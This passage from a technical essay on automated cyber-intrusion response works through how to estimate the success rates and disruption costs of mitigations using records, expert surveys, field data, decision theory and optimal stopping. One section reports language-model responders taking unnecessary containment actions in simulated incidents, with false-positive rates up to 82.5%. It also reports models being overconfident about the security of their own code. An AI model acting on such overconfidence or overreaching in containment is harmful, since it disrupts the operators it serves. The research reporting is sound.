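### Why silence is weak evidence of success

Alarms can stop for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. In the first vandalism run, Foo and colleagues marked two of the last three mitigations as failures, but ADEPTS raised its effectiveness estimates for both by 10% because the third, the reboot, had ended the attack and stopped the alarms. In one attack run by Wu and colleagues, the attacker took over the web server by a method that none of the detectors could pick up. The researchers counted two mitigations in that attack as successes because these prevented further access to the database, although the attacker had already reached some of the data.

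The resulting error can be large. Suppose the online shop blocks an address after each of 100 alarms, with q and s both at 0.3. No further alarms follow the 70 false ones. The block stops 9 of the 30 real attacks, and if the detectors miss a third of the other 21, another 7 produce no further alarms. The shop then logs 86 successes in 100 for a mitigation that works 30% of the time. Excluding the false alarms would leave 16 apparent successes in 30, still nearly twice the true rate.

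A better record requires investigating at least a sample of cases to establish whether the attack was real and what it cost. The responder can then update s by counting. Suppose the shop gives its starting estimate of 0.9 for isolation the same weight as ten past attacks. If isolation works in two of the next five, the new estimate is (9 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.73. The effectiveness figures in ADEPTS can't be probabilities, because they started at 1.1 and one of them reached 1.54.

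A later version of ADEPTS, described in *The Search for Optimality in Online Intrusion Response* (Wu, Modelo-Howard and colleagues, 2007), treated effectiveness as a probability. It searched for the set of mitigations with the lowest total of expected attack damage and disruption, which is close to maximising net benefit. With poor starting estimates, it did worse than the original until about the sixteenth repetition of the same attack. In another test, 20 earlier runs of a related attack gave it an advantage for about eight runs.

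Few organisations will face the same serious attack 16 times, so the starting estimates matter a great deal. These tests showed that the system could learn, but they can't supply estimates of how often a block or a reboot stops a real intruder, because the attacks were simulated. A program on each machine produced the signs of a successful attack step without breaking in, and the researchers could vary how often mitigations worked.

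### Asking experts

Defenders without a useful record can ask experts. Experts often estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and two such estimates give the success probability of a mitigation:

s = 1 − (chance that the attack succeeds with the mitigation) / (chance that it succeeds without)

*Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011) reports estimates from 15 participants in an international cyber-defence exercise, collected before it began. They estimated how likely an attacker was to run their own code on a machine in the network in eight situations, and the average estimates were between 43% and 86%. They disagreed most about attackers without a user account on the target service, where the standard deviation was between 22 and 30 percentage points.

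The experts gave attackers an average 77% chance of success across the situations with a user account and 48% without one. The formula then gives an s of about 0.37 for denying an attacker an account. The experts saw no benefit in non-executable memory, a common protection that stops a computer from running code hidden among its data. Their average was 64% with it and 61% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that attackers can work around this protection unless the machine also has others, such as one that shuffles where programs sit in memory. An s for one mitigation may therefore be wrong on a network with different defences.

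Holm, Sommestad and colleagues compared experts' estimates with attacks carried out during an exercise and found the experts "fairly inaccurate" (*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*). They thought giving more weight to the more expert participants would probably help. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) combined expert estimates for 24 attack scenarios using Cooke's method, which gives more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers.

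Questions that test experts' judgement are hard to write when there are few observations, and experience and self-rated knowledge may not be good substitutes. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) covers four cyber-security surveys with 271 participants. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with how well people's estimates matched observations. Agreement with the other experts was a better indicator, with an average correlation of 0.41. A defender who cannot test the experts should probably give more weight to the majority view than to the most senior expert's, though the whole group can be wrong.

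The answer also depends on which attackers the experts have in mind. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made attack programs, chosen using the results of a vulnerability scan. Only eight succeeded. The experts were picturing skilled attackers who could adapt their tools, so this result doesn't contradict them. But counting blocked attacks can be misleading, because a firewall that stopped all 1,223 attempts would have prevented only eight break-ins.

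### Field data

Large-scale records exist for some mitigations, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity (such as a code from a phone) in addition to a password. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. The service automatically asked for the second proof if an account had multi-factor authentication, so the mitigation was automated and had a low disruption cost.

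Specialists reviewed a sample of the logins to see which accounts attackers had taken over. The researchers then estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of all accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it. The formula used for the expert estimates, which is also used for vaccines, gives an effectiveness of 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.2%.

This figure equals s only if the two groups would have been equally at risk without multi-factor authentication. Organisations that turn it on probably take other precautions too, which would make it look more effective than it is. But the difference is too large for other precautions to explain easily. Even if the protected accounts would have faced only a tenth of the other accounts' risk without it, s would still be about 92%. Another reason for caution is that the researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the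 service.

Meyer and colleagues also measured the effect more directly, using 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication on which attackers had tried a leaked password. The second proof stopped 98.6% of these real attacks; without it, a correct password would usually have let the attacker in. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's phone app. An attacker whose login is blocked may still cause the loss by deceiving another employee.

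The effectiveness of a login check depends more on the type of attacker than on the type of code. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Targeted attacks therefore got through six times as often as bulk phishing. A company that mostly faces targeted attacks would overestimate its protection if it used an average dominated by automated ones.

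Insurance claims could help estimate B because they put a price on the damage. But a claim covers the whole loss, including damage done before the first alarm, which does not count toward B. Claims also leave out losses below the deductible, so the average claim is larger than the average loss. Comparing insured firms with and without a given control is a doubtful way to estimate s, because firms with one control tend to have others. Insurers may also reject applicants with weak security, so insured firms without the control could be unusually safe in other respects. Exploit-prediction scores, which estimate how likely attackers are to use a given software flaw, are relevant to q but not to s.

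A vendor's account of one stopped attack can't provide an estimate of s, because vendors choose which stories to publish. Out of 1,000 attacks, a product with an s of 0.1 would stop about 100, and one with an s of 0.9 would stop about 900. Either vendor could truthfully publish a success story, so a single story does little to distinguish the two products.

The account also can't show what would have happened without the product. Even a true account may leave out the most important loss. For example, an account of the database attack that Wu and colleagues ran could correctly report that two mitigations cut the attacker off, but not mention the data the attacker had already reached. A buyer needs to know how many real attacks the product acted on, how many losses it prevented and over what period, and how similar attacks turned out where it wasn't used.

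### Estimates by language models

Security software increasingly takes its probabilities from language models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads an alarm and the events behind it, then returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter version, the system closes the alarm without further review.

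Developers can tell a model how to choose this confidence score. Under the instructions in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a model should reserve confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and should not call an alarm false just because it found no related threats. This advice is sensible, but developers still have to compare verdicts with outcomes to learn whether those given 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

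Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, made such a comparison at CrowdStrike. They trained a model to reason about alarms from Windows computers before labelling each one malicious or benign. The probability the model assigned to its label was useless as a measure of confidence. The model had already stated its conclusion in its reasoning, so the probability was close to 1 whether the label was right or wrong. The researchers trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate the probability that the label was correct. A model without this extra training could not pick out any alarms at the level of reliability they required.

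They set the cut-off on 59,162 alarms from a two-week period so that 98.0% of the alarms the system confidently called benign really were benign. Among 42,686 alarms from the following week, that share fell to 90.8%. The error rate for these verdicts therefore rose from 2% to 9.2%, even though the alarms came from the same security centre.

These probabilities are estimates of q. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested four models as responders and also reports their "calibration", but he uses the word to mean restraint in acting. In 40 simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 took containment measures every time, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5%, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Newer models have since replaced both. When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took unnecessary measures, which produced the false positives. A model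 could produce accurate probabilities and still act too readily if it gave too little weight to disruption.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tests whether models can judge if the code they have written is secure. This is closer to s, because it is much like judging whether a patch will work. The study covers three models and four ways of obtaining their confidence, including asking for a number and checking whether repeated answers agree. The models were systematically overconfident, and changing the randomness of their answers made little difference. A responder that accepted such a model's confidence in its own patch would tend to overestimate the loss prevented.

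None of these measurements shows how well a model can predict whether blocking an address or isolating a server will work. To find out, researchers could define the period and the loss, ask a model for s before each mitigation, and have investigators establish what happened. This would take time because only real attacks count. If a model gave an s of 0.9 in 30 real attacks and the mitigation worked in 27 of them, the true success rate could still plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.97.

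## Putting a value on disruption and on very large losses

The disruption cost, C, is easier to observe than the success probability because the online shop incurs it every time it uses a mitigation, although much of it is never invoiced. *Joint Security-vs-QoS Game Theoretical Optimization for Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2023) lists equipment, software, labour, licences and the loss from dissatisfied users among the costs of a mitigation. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues describe a website that asks suspicious users for a second proof of identity. Staff have to set up and maintain the check, and some honest customers may leave for a competitor. The researchers suggest measuring such side effects by the change in the organisation's productivity.

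Sales figures overstate the cost of lost service. Suppose isolating the shop's server would keep it offline for ten hours, when it would normally take $145,000 of orders. If half of the customers come back later, the shop loses $72,500 of sales. It keeps the unsold goods, so at a profit margin of 40% it loses $29,000 of profit. Another $1,000 of staff time brings the disruption cost C to $30,000.

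A mitigation can also destroy evidence. Rebooting a server erases its working memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and commands, while isolating it from the network leaves the memory intact. Without that evidence, the shop may have to warn every customer because it can't tell whose records the intruder copied. Suppose that, if the attack is real, a reboot has a 20% chance of forcing the shop to spend an extra $25,000 on warnings. At q = 0.3, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 × $25,000 = $1,500 to the average cost of a reboot.

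C should include only the harm that the mitigation adds to what the attack would do anyway. *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (Soikkeli, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) shows that this can change which machine a defender should deal with first. Its example is a small organisation that runs an online shop and an order-tracking app. An attacker has taken down a server that the app needs and could next attack one that the shop needs. A defender who wanted only to contain the attack would patch the shop's server first, which takes the shop offline while the app is still down. Repairing the app's server first interrupts nothing that still works. The attacker may reach the shop's server in the meantime, but even then the defender can lose less overall if replacing a compromised server takes less time than patching a healthy one. In simulated attacks,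 choosing by total cost was more cost-efficient than always containing the attack or always patching the flaw that the attacker had just used.

### How disruption spreads

Soikkeli and colleagues calculate disruption with a service-dependency model, a map of which parts of a system depend on which others. Every component has an availability between 0 (stopped) and 1 (working normally). Some components stop if any of their suppliers, the components they depend on, stops. Others keep working as long as one supplier is fully available. A component can also degrade gradually, with an availability equal to the average of its suppliers'. An attack on the component itself reduces its availability further. If the attack removes 70% of the component's capacity, the model multiplies its availability by 0.3.

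The cost of a patch is then its direct cost plus the value of the customer services lost in each period while staff install it. Suppose the shop has two web servers that rely on the same database, either server can handle all of its orders, and the shop loses $2,900 of profit for every hour it can't take orders. Isolating one web server for ten hours loses no orders, while isolating the database for the same time costs $29,000. If an attack has already disabled one web server, isolating the other for ten hours also costs $29,000. A responder that gives each mitigation a fixed price would therefore get the cost of isolating a web server wrong either before or after the attack.

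Soikkeli and colleagues give a value only to the services that customers use. The model they started from gave every component its own value, which risks counting the same loss twice. If the database and the website were each valued at $2,900 an hour, stopping the database, which also stops the website, would seem to cost $5,800 an hour.

*A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response*, which introduced RORI, also uses a map of this kind, and criticises earlier methods for favouring availability over confidentiality and integrity. A mitigation can harm all three. For example, if a company shuts down its email, staff may send customer records through their personal accounts.

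### Financial and operational assessments

*Selection of Pareto-efficient response plans based on financial and operational assessments* (Motzek, Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues, 2017) assesses each response twice. The financial assessment uses the improved RORI formula but includes only direct costs, such as installation and maintenance, in the response cost. The operational assessment estimates the probability that the response itself will stop the company from operating as intended.

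The operational assessment starts from a map that links computers to business functions, functions to business processes, and processes to the company. Each link has a probability that one item fails if the item it depends on fails. Suppose shutting down a file server has a 0.8 chance of stopping invoicing, and stopping invoicing has a 0.5 chance of stopping deliveries. The chance of failure along this route is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a second, separate route has a 0.2 chance of stopping deliveries, they stop with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

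Experts in the business supplied the probabilities for functions and processes. For links between computers, Motzek and colleagues used network traffic. If a workstation receives 30% of its data from one database, they assign a probability of 0.3 that the workstation fails if the database does. An outside specialist judged the resulting map reasonable. But traffic is a rough guide to importance, since a login server may send little data and still be indispensable.

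They tried the method at an electricity distributor, on a threat to its data, and valued that threat at €12 million a year. The last three columns of the table give the probability that the mitigation itself impairs the company.

| Mitigation | Direct cost | RORI | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down web server | €50 | 1.58% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
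| Shut down file server | €50 | 1.58% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Restart file server | €50 | 0.16% | 36.6% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Patch file server | €500 | 15.81% | 3.6% | 37.2% | 0% |

The two shutdowns have the same direct cost and the same RORI, so a responder using RORI alone could not choose between them, even though shutting down the file server is almost six times as likely to impair the company. Patching the server appears safe at first but risky later because the researchers assumed that a patch eventually forces a restart.

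To get C, these probabilities must be multiplied by the average cost of impairment. If that cost were €1 million, shutting down the file server would have an expected disruption cost of €408,000, over 8,000 times its direct cost. Motzek and colleagues count the company as impaired whenever it is not operating fully as intended, so a short delay counts the same as a long blackout. Their method also calculates each period separately, so damage in the short term does not carry over into the medium term.

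### Rare but very large disruption

A mitigation that usually causes little disruption can occasionally cause very large losses. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers, intended to help the software detect a new attack technique. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, and they could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

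*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a run of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had failures by 17 November. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

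Of these outages, only the NSA's has a reported connection to a security mitigation. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to patching after an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some systems did not come back up as expected. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The delay between installation and outage shows that a record of the first day after a change can miss the largest disruption.

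Even a long record may contain no very large losses. Suppose isolating the shop's server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the order database, which would cost another $500,000. This adds only $500 to the average C. But the shop has a 61% chance of carrying out 500 isolations without corrupting the database, and an estimate based on its records would then put this cost at zero.

The average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 1,000 shops face this risk independently and each isolates a server, about one of them will lose its database. If the risk instead comes from a fault in software they all use, then 999 times out of 1,000 no shop loses anything, and the other time every shop does. The average number of failures is the same, but each affected shop would probably lose more in the second case, because all 1,000 would need the same repair staff at once. After July 2024,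 CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before reaching the rest. An automated responder in charge of many servers could also apply mitigations in stages, though this would leave some servers exposed for longer, or it could prefer mitigations that staff can quickly reverse.

### Costs in different units

Some costs are hard to express in dollars. A hospital that may have to isolate its records server must weigh stolen records against delayed treatment, and its doctors, accountants and security staff are unlikely to agree on the relative weights. Some designers use ratings instead of dollar values, as researchers did for availability in a test on a Swedish cyber range (a practice network). In *Survivor* (2019), an administrator rates how much each response would reduce the quality of a service and how harmful each kind of malicious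 behaviour would be. The system never applies a response rated "critical", which means that the response would disable a core function.

A ban like this amounts to an infinite C. Taking orders is a core function of the online shop, so the responder could never isolate the server, even if an attack were certain and isolation had a net benefit of $150,000. The lower ratings rank responses but don't measure the differences between them, so a responder can't subtract a "moderate" disruption from an expected loss of $54,000.

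Another approach keeps the measures separate and rules out an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that remain are called Pareto-efficient. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) searches for such options using three measures: the likelihood that an attack succeeds, the probability of severe impact, and the availability of the system. The paper applies the method to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and to hypothetical attacks on solar power equipment and a railway.

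Such a list may not narrow the choice much. Here are the shop's options, measured by the chance of losing the $200,000 and the disruption cost.

| Option | Chance of the $200,000 loss | Disruption cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 30% | $0 |
| Block one address | 21% | $1,000 |
| Isolate the server | 3% | $30,000 |
| Shut the shop | 0.3% | $80,000 |

Each option that lowers risk further also causes more disruption, so the method keeps all four. It would rule out a reboot that costs $35,000 and works 80% of the time, because isolating costs less and is more reliable.

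Someone still has to choose from the list, and any choice implies a trade-off. By expected value, isolating the server instead of blocking the address makes sense only if avoiding the loss is worth at least $161,000, which is the switching value for that choice. Shutting the shop instead of isolating the server costs another $50,000 and cuts the chance of the loss by 2.7 percentage points, so it makes sense only if avoiding the loss is worth at least $1.85 million. A list is useful because managers who disagree about the value of the customer records can still agree to isolate the server if their values all fall between $161,000 and $1.85 million.

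Motzek and colleagues compared 797 combinations of mitigations at the electricity distributor. The one with the highest RORI (97%) used nine mitigations and had a 40.8% chance of impairing the company in the short term. They then looked for a plan that came close to the best result on every measure, loosening the definition of "close" until one plan met it. This plan left out all three mitigations that affected the file server, which lowered the RORI to 83% and the short-term chance of impairment to 10.8%.

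The RORI figures imply that the compromise gives up about €1.6 million a year in net benefit, before counting disruption, to reduce the short-term chance of impairment by 30 percentage points. Over one year, and counting only short-term disruption, it is the better plan if impairment would cost more than about €5.4 million. The researchers did not need to estimate that cost because they gave equal weight to RORI and the three probabilities of impairment, though the company might not have chosen that weighting.

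Analysts can also make trade-offs before they produce a list. Huang and colleagues calculate availability by giving each component an impact rating, a weighted average of several kinds of harm. Safety has a weight of 1, operations 0.75 and money 0.25. An operator who used different weights might get a different list. They also had no field data on how often mitigations cause failures, so for illustration they set the probability at 0.5 for every mitigation. The availability scores therefore can't show that one kind of mitigation is inherently more disruptive than another.

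To set priorities, they repeat the search 100 times and look for the weaknesses whose mitigation ranks consistently high in the best plans. This tests whether the recommendation is stable, but not whether the operator would accept the loss of availability. An automated responder has to act when the alarm sounds, so somebody must decide beforehand what loss of availability is acceptable in exchange for the added security.

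### Risk aversion

The implied values for the shop are based on expected money, which suits the national retailer but not the family business with $150,000 in the bank. A common way to account for this difference is exponential utility, which gives a loss of L a weight of e^(L/R), where e is about 2.718 and R is the owner's risk tolerance. Each extra dollar of loss therefore counts for more than the one before. Someone with a risk tolerance of $100,000 would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins $100,000 or loses $50,000.

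The responder averages these weights and converts the result back into dollars. This gives the certainty-equivalent loss, the sure loss that the owner would find exactly as bad as the gamble. If p is the chance that the attack causes the loss, which is q(1 − s), then

certainty-equivalent loss = C + R × ln(1 − p + p × e^(B/R))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R at $100,000, a $200,000 loss has a weight of e² = 7.39 and no loss has a weight of 1. For doing nothing, the average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.92. Its logarithm is 1.07, so the certainty-equivalent loss is about $107,000.

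| Option | Expected loss | Certainty-equivalent loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $60,000 | $107,000 |
| Block one address | $43,000 | $86,100 |
| Isolate the server | $36,000 | $47,500 |
| Shut the shop | $80,600 | $81,900 |

Isolating the server is still best, but shutting the shop moves from last place to second. Measured by expected money, shutting the shop was $20,600 worse than doing nothing, but now it is about $25,100 better. The family would rather accept an almost certain cost of $80,000 than pay $1,000 and face a 21% chance of losing $200,000. If the responder couldn't isolate the server, it should shut the shop instead of blocking the address.

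That preference depends on the risk tolerance, R. Blocking is again better than shutting down once R is above about $110,000. With a tolerance of $10 million, which might suit the national retailer, the certainty-equivalent loss from doing nothing is $60,400, almost the same as the expected loss.

A lower risk tolerance does not always favour a stronger mitigation. Shutting the shop becomes the best option when R falls below about $42,000, but isolating is better again below about $22,000. An owner that cautious cares mostly about the worst case, and the shop loses $280,000 if a shutdown fails, compared with $230,000 if isolation fails.

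Risk aversion applies to disruption as well as to attacks. The 1-in-1,000 chance that isolation corrupts the order database, which would cost $500,000, adds $500 to the expected loss but about $13,800 to the certainty-equivalent loss when R is $100,000. Isolating is still the best option, but by a much smaller margin.

Exponential utility gives implausible answers when a loss is many times larger than the risk tolerance. If the corrupted database would cost $2 million, the same 1-in-1,000 chance would add $1.3 million to the certainty-equivalent loss, and hardly any owner would pay that much to remove such a small risk. One remedy is to cap the loss at the value of the business, since the owners of a limited company can't normally lose more than they have put into it. The cap describes the owners' risk correctly but leaves out what creditors and customers would lose if the business failed.

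## Acting now, waiting or investigating first

A responder who follows the net-benefit rule chooses a mitigation as if they could act only once. Most responses are a series of choices, and an early one can change which options remain, how disruptive they are and how much the responder knows. The mitigation with the highest net benefit on its own may therefore be a poor first choice.

Iannucci and Abdelwahed, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Autonomic Security Management*, modelled a computing cluster in which each response takes a set time and is possible only under certain conditions. Rebooting a machine after an intruder exploits a software flaw takes 60 seconds and works 30% of the time. If the reboot failed, a short-sighted controller, which always chose the quickest available step, quarantined the machine, which takes five seconds. Quarantine ruled out the software update that would have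 removed the flaw, so after the controller made a useless backup, somebody had to repair the machine by hand, which takes an hour. A controller that planned ahead skipped the quarantine, made the backup and installed the update. Using the model's timings, its most likely plan takes 71 minutes, compared with 121 for the short-sighted controller.

In simulations that used the researchers' own estimates of how long each step takes, planning ahead cut the time to resolve a threat by up to 56% and never lengthened it. The short-sighted controller was cruder than the net-benefit rule because it accounted only for the cost of the next step, not the loss that step would prevent. But the net-benefit rule can also be short-sighted if C leaves out the value of the options that a mitigation removes.

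### What a check is worth

The online shop's responder could also investigate before acting. The value of information is the increase in expected net benefit from learning something before choosing.

Suppose an analyst can tell instantly and without error whether the shop's alarm is real. If it is, the shop isolates the server, for a net benefit of 0.9 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $150,000. If it isn't, the shop does nothing. The average net benefit is 0.3 × $150,000 = $45,000, compared with $24,000 for isolating the server without a check. The check is therefore worth up to $21,000, because it spares the shop a needless $30,000 disruption in 70% of such alarms.

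A check that can't change the choice is worth nothing. For example, if the result would move q from 0.3 to either 0.25 or 0.5, the shop would isolate the server either way. A perfect check is worth most when q is at the threshold between two mitigations. It is worth $22,750 at q = 0.242, the threshold between blocking and isolating. It is worth only $3,000 at q = 0.9, because the alarm is probably real anyway, and $150 at q = 0.001.

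Real analysts make mistakes, so suppose the analyst recognises 90% of real attacks and mistakes 10% of false alarms for attacks. A verdict of "attack" raises q to 0.79, and the shop isolates the server. A verdict of "no attack" lowers q to 0.045, which is still enough to justify blocking the address. The average net benefit is $39,540, so this less reliable check is worth $15,540.

Checks also take time. If the delay forfeits a fraction f of the preventable loss, the net benefit of checking first is

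0.3 × [0.9 × $200,000 × (1 − f) − $30,000]

This falls to $24,000, the value of isolating at once, when f is about 0.39. If an intruder does $20,000 of damage an hour for ten hours, a check is worth making only if it takes less than 3.9 hours. At q = 0.9 the limit is about 11 minutes. If the intruder copies everything in the first few minutes, almost any check by a person is too slow.

### Acting while the check runs

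The shop can also block the intruder's address during the check. Suppose the check takes two hours, and that delay forfeits $40,000 of the preventable loss in a real attack. Blocking costs $1,000 and has a 0.3 chance of holding the intruder off for those two hours. If that chance is independent of whether isolation works later, blocking raises the net benefit of checking first from $34,200 to $36,440. It also makes longer checks worthwhile, since checking first is now better than isolating at once as long as the delay forfeits less than 53% of the preventable loss.

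Another option is to isolate the server immediately and reconnect it if the alarm proves false. Ten hours offline costs the shop $29,000 in lost profit and $1,000 in staff time. Two hours offline costs $6,800, because lost profit falls to $5,800 but staff time still costs $1,000.

| Plan | Net benefit at q = 0.3 | Net benefit at q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate for ten hours without checking | $24,000 | −$12,000 |
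| Check, then isolate if the attack is real | $34,200 | $11,400 |
| Block the address, check, then isolate if the attack is real | $36,440 | $11,480 |
| Isolate, check, then reconnect if the alarm is false | $40,240 | $8,880 |

At q = 0.3, the best plan is to isolate the server first and investigate afterwards. At q = 0.1, this would take the server offline needlessly too often, so the milder block is better. Because the shop can reconnect the server early, the plan beats doing nothing whenever q is above 0.043, compared with 0.167 if the server must stay offline for a fixed ten hours. The benefit of reconnecting early depends on disruption building up hour by hour. If isolating the server for even a minute would corrupt the day's orders, reconnecting early would save little.

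### Hidden attacks and changing beliefs

With more than one check and more than one decision, listing every plan by hand soon becomes impractical. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process. It has a hidden state, such as "no attack", "intruder scanning" or "intruder copying records". The responder receives observations, such as alarms, that are more likely in some states than in others. The responder's actions can change the state or bring better observations, and each combination of state and action has a cost. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

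The responder's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states. If the only states are "attack" and "no attack", the belief is simply q. Bayes' rule updates it after each observation:

new q = q × a / [q × a + (1 − q) × n]

where a is the probability of the observation during an attack and n is its probability when there is no attack. Suppose that in any half-hour the logs show a large outgoing transfer 60% of the time during an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. If the shop starts at q = 0.3 and sees a transfer, q rises to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. If it sees none, q falls to 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16. Between observations, the model also adjusts the belief for the chance that an attack has begun, advanced or ended.

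A solution to the model is a policy that gives an action for every possible belief and minimises the total expected cost, now and later. Checking is an ordinary action that takes time and produces a more informative observation. The main obstacle is that computing the exact best policy is impractical for most realistic networks, so designers use approximations.

### A web server and a worm

Kreidl and Frazier (2004), in *Feedback Control Applied to Survivability*, built an automated responder of this kind to defend a Linux web server against a worm, a program that breaks into a machine and then uses it to attack others. They balanced the failure cost of letting the attack advance with the maintenance cost of defending against it, including harm to legitimate programs.

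Their model had one state for normal operation and five for successive stages of the attack, from scanning the server to spreading from it. Five times a second, the responder checked three anomaly detectors for alerts and updated its belief about the current state. It could wait, stop the most recent suspicious program or call for a full recovery, which in practice would take the server offline. The researchers estimated most of the probabilities from recordings of normal activity and attacks, but they had to guess how often attacks begin.

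In one live run, the responder stopped the worm before it gained full control of the server, though it also stopped a harmless program while the worm was still scanning. In another, it defeated a version of the worm that broke in through a flaw not included in the recordings. Kreidl and Frazier compared the responder with a simple rule that used the same detectors and responses but treated any alert as proof of an attack. Both stopped the worm, but in the three minutes of normal operation before the attack, the simple rule stopped harmless programs three times and the belief-based responder stopped none. A single weak alert only slightly raises the responder's belief that an attack is under way, and a few normal readings lower it again.

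Kreidl and Frazier acknowledge that each of these results comes from a single run. The simple rule was also a weak baseline, and a rule that waited for several alerts in a row might have done nearly as well as their responder. They set the responder's thresholds by hand because the best policy was too hard to compute. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for combining alerts over time than for optimising the response.

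### When a simple threshold is enough

Some of these problems have a much simpler solution because the defender only has to decide when to act. These are called optimal stopping problems. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models intrusion response this way. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts alerts and login attempts, updates q, and either waits or takes the next action on a fixed list. In the paper's test network, the actions were revoking users' security certificates, then blocking suspicious addresses, and finally cutting off all outside traffic.

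If the list has only one action, the best policy is to take it as soon as q reaches a certain threshold, a result that also appears in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021). Plotted against q, the expected payoff from acting now is a straight line, as in the net-benefit formula. The expected payoff from the best policy is a convex curve that never falls below this line, because the defender can adapt to later evidence. Such a curve can coincide with the line over only one unbroken range of q. Acting is right when an attack is certain, so this range extends up to q = 1, and its lower end is the threshold.

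With several actions, the proof also requires, roughly, that higher counts of alerts and logins are always stronger evidence of an attack. Each action then has its own threshold, at least as high as the one before it. The defender revokes certificates on fairly weak evidence and saves the complete cut-off for the strongest. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the same formulation.

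A stopping threshold usually differs from the action threshold for a one-time choice because it includes the value of waiting. Suppose isolating the server commits the shop to ten hours offline, but the shop can first wait half an hour to see whether the logs show a large transfer. Waiting lets a real intruder do another $10,000 of damage. At q = 0.3, isolating now is worth $24,000, while waiting and then choosing the best mitigation is worth $29,370. Isolating immediately is better only when q is above about 0.38, compared with 0.242 if the shop could not wait.

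A single threshold can't describe the policy if the defender must distinguish between several kinds of attack, because its belief is then no longer a single number. It also can't describe the policy if the defender can choose freely among mitigations instead of following a fixed order. Even where one threshold is enough, its usefulness depends on how well the alarms distinguish attacks from normal traffic. In Hammar and Stadler's test network, the alerts from the most skilled attacker looked mostly like those from normal traffic, so they would hardly change q.

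Hammar and Stadler also assumed that an attack has a 1% probability of beginning in each 30-second step, which means it begins after about 50 minutes on average. On a network where attacks are much rarer, the belief would start lower and it would take far more evidence to reach the threshold. They approximated the thresholds with a program that tested slightly higher and slightly lower values in simulated attacks and repeatedly adjusted the thresholds in the direction that scored better.

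### Letting part of an attack continue

Even when an attack is certain, restoring a failed service before stopping the attack's spread can cost less, as in the order-tracking example from Soikkeli and colleagues. They turned this idea into a general method. For each patch under consideration, the method calculates where the attacker could go in the next few steps and how likely each path is. It then compares the average cost of lost service and repairs with and without the patch, adds an estimate of what the patch would save in future attacks, and subtracts the patch's direct cost. The responder applies the patch with the highest total only if that total is positive.

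Soikkeli and colleagues simulated 100 attacks on each of 300 randomly generated networks with 10, 20 or 50 components. Total costs were 53–54% lower than under a policy of always containing the attack when the defender detected it immediately, and 46–51% lower when detection was late. The containment policy kept taking healthy machines offline to patch them. The attacker had only a 30% chance of advancing in each time step, so this policy often caused a guaranteed outage to prevent a move that might not have come for some time.

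The method had a smaller advantage over always patching the flaw that the attacker had just used. On networks with 20 components, it saved about 1% when the defender noticed the first step of the attack, 11% when one step went unnoticed and 19% when two did. The defender has little to decide until the attacker holds several machines and the defender must choose which to deal with first.

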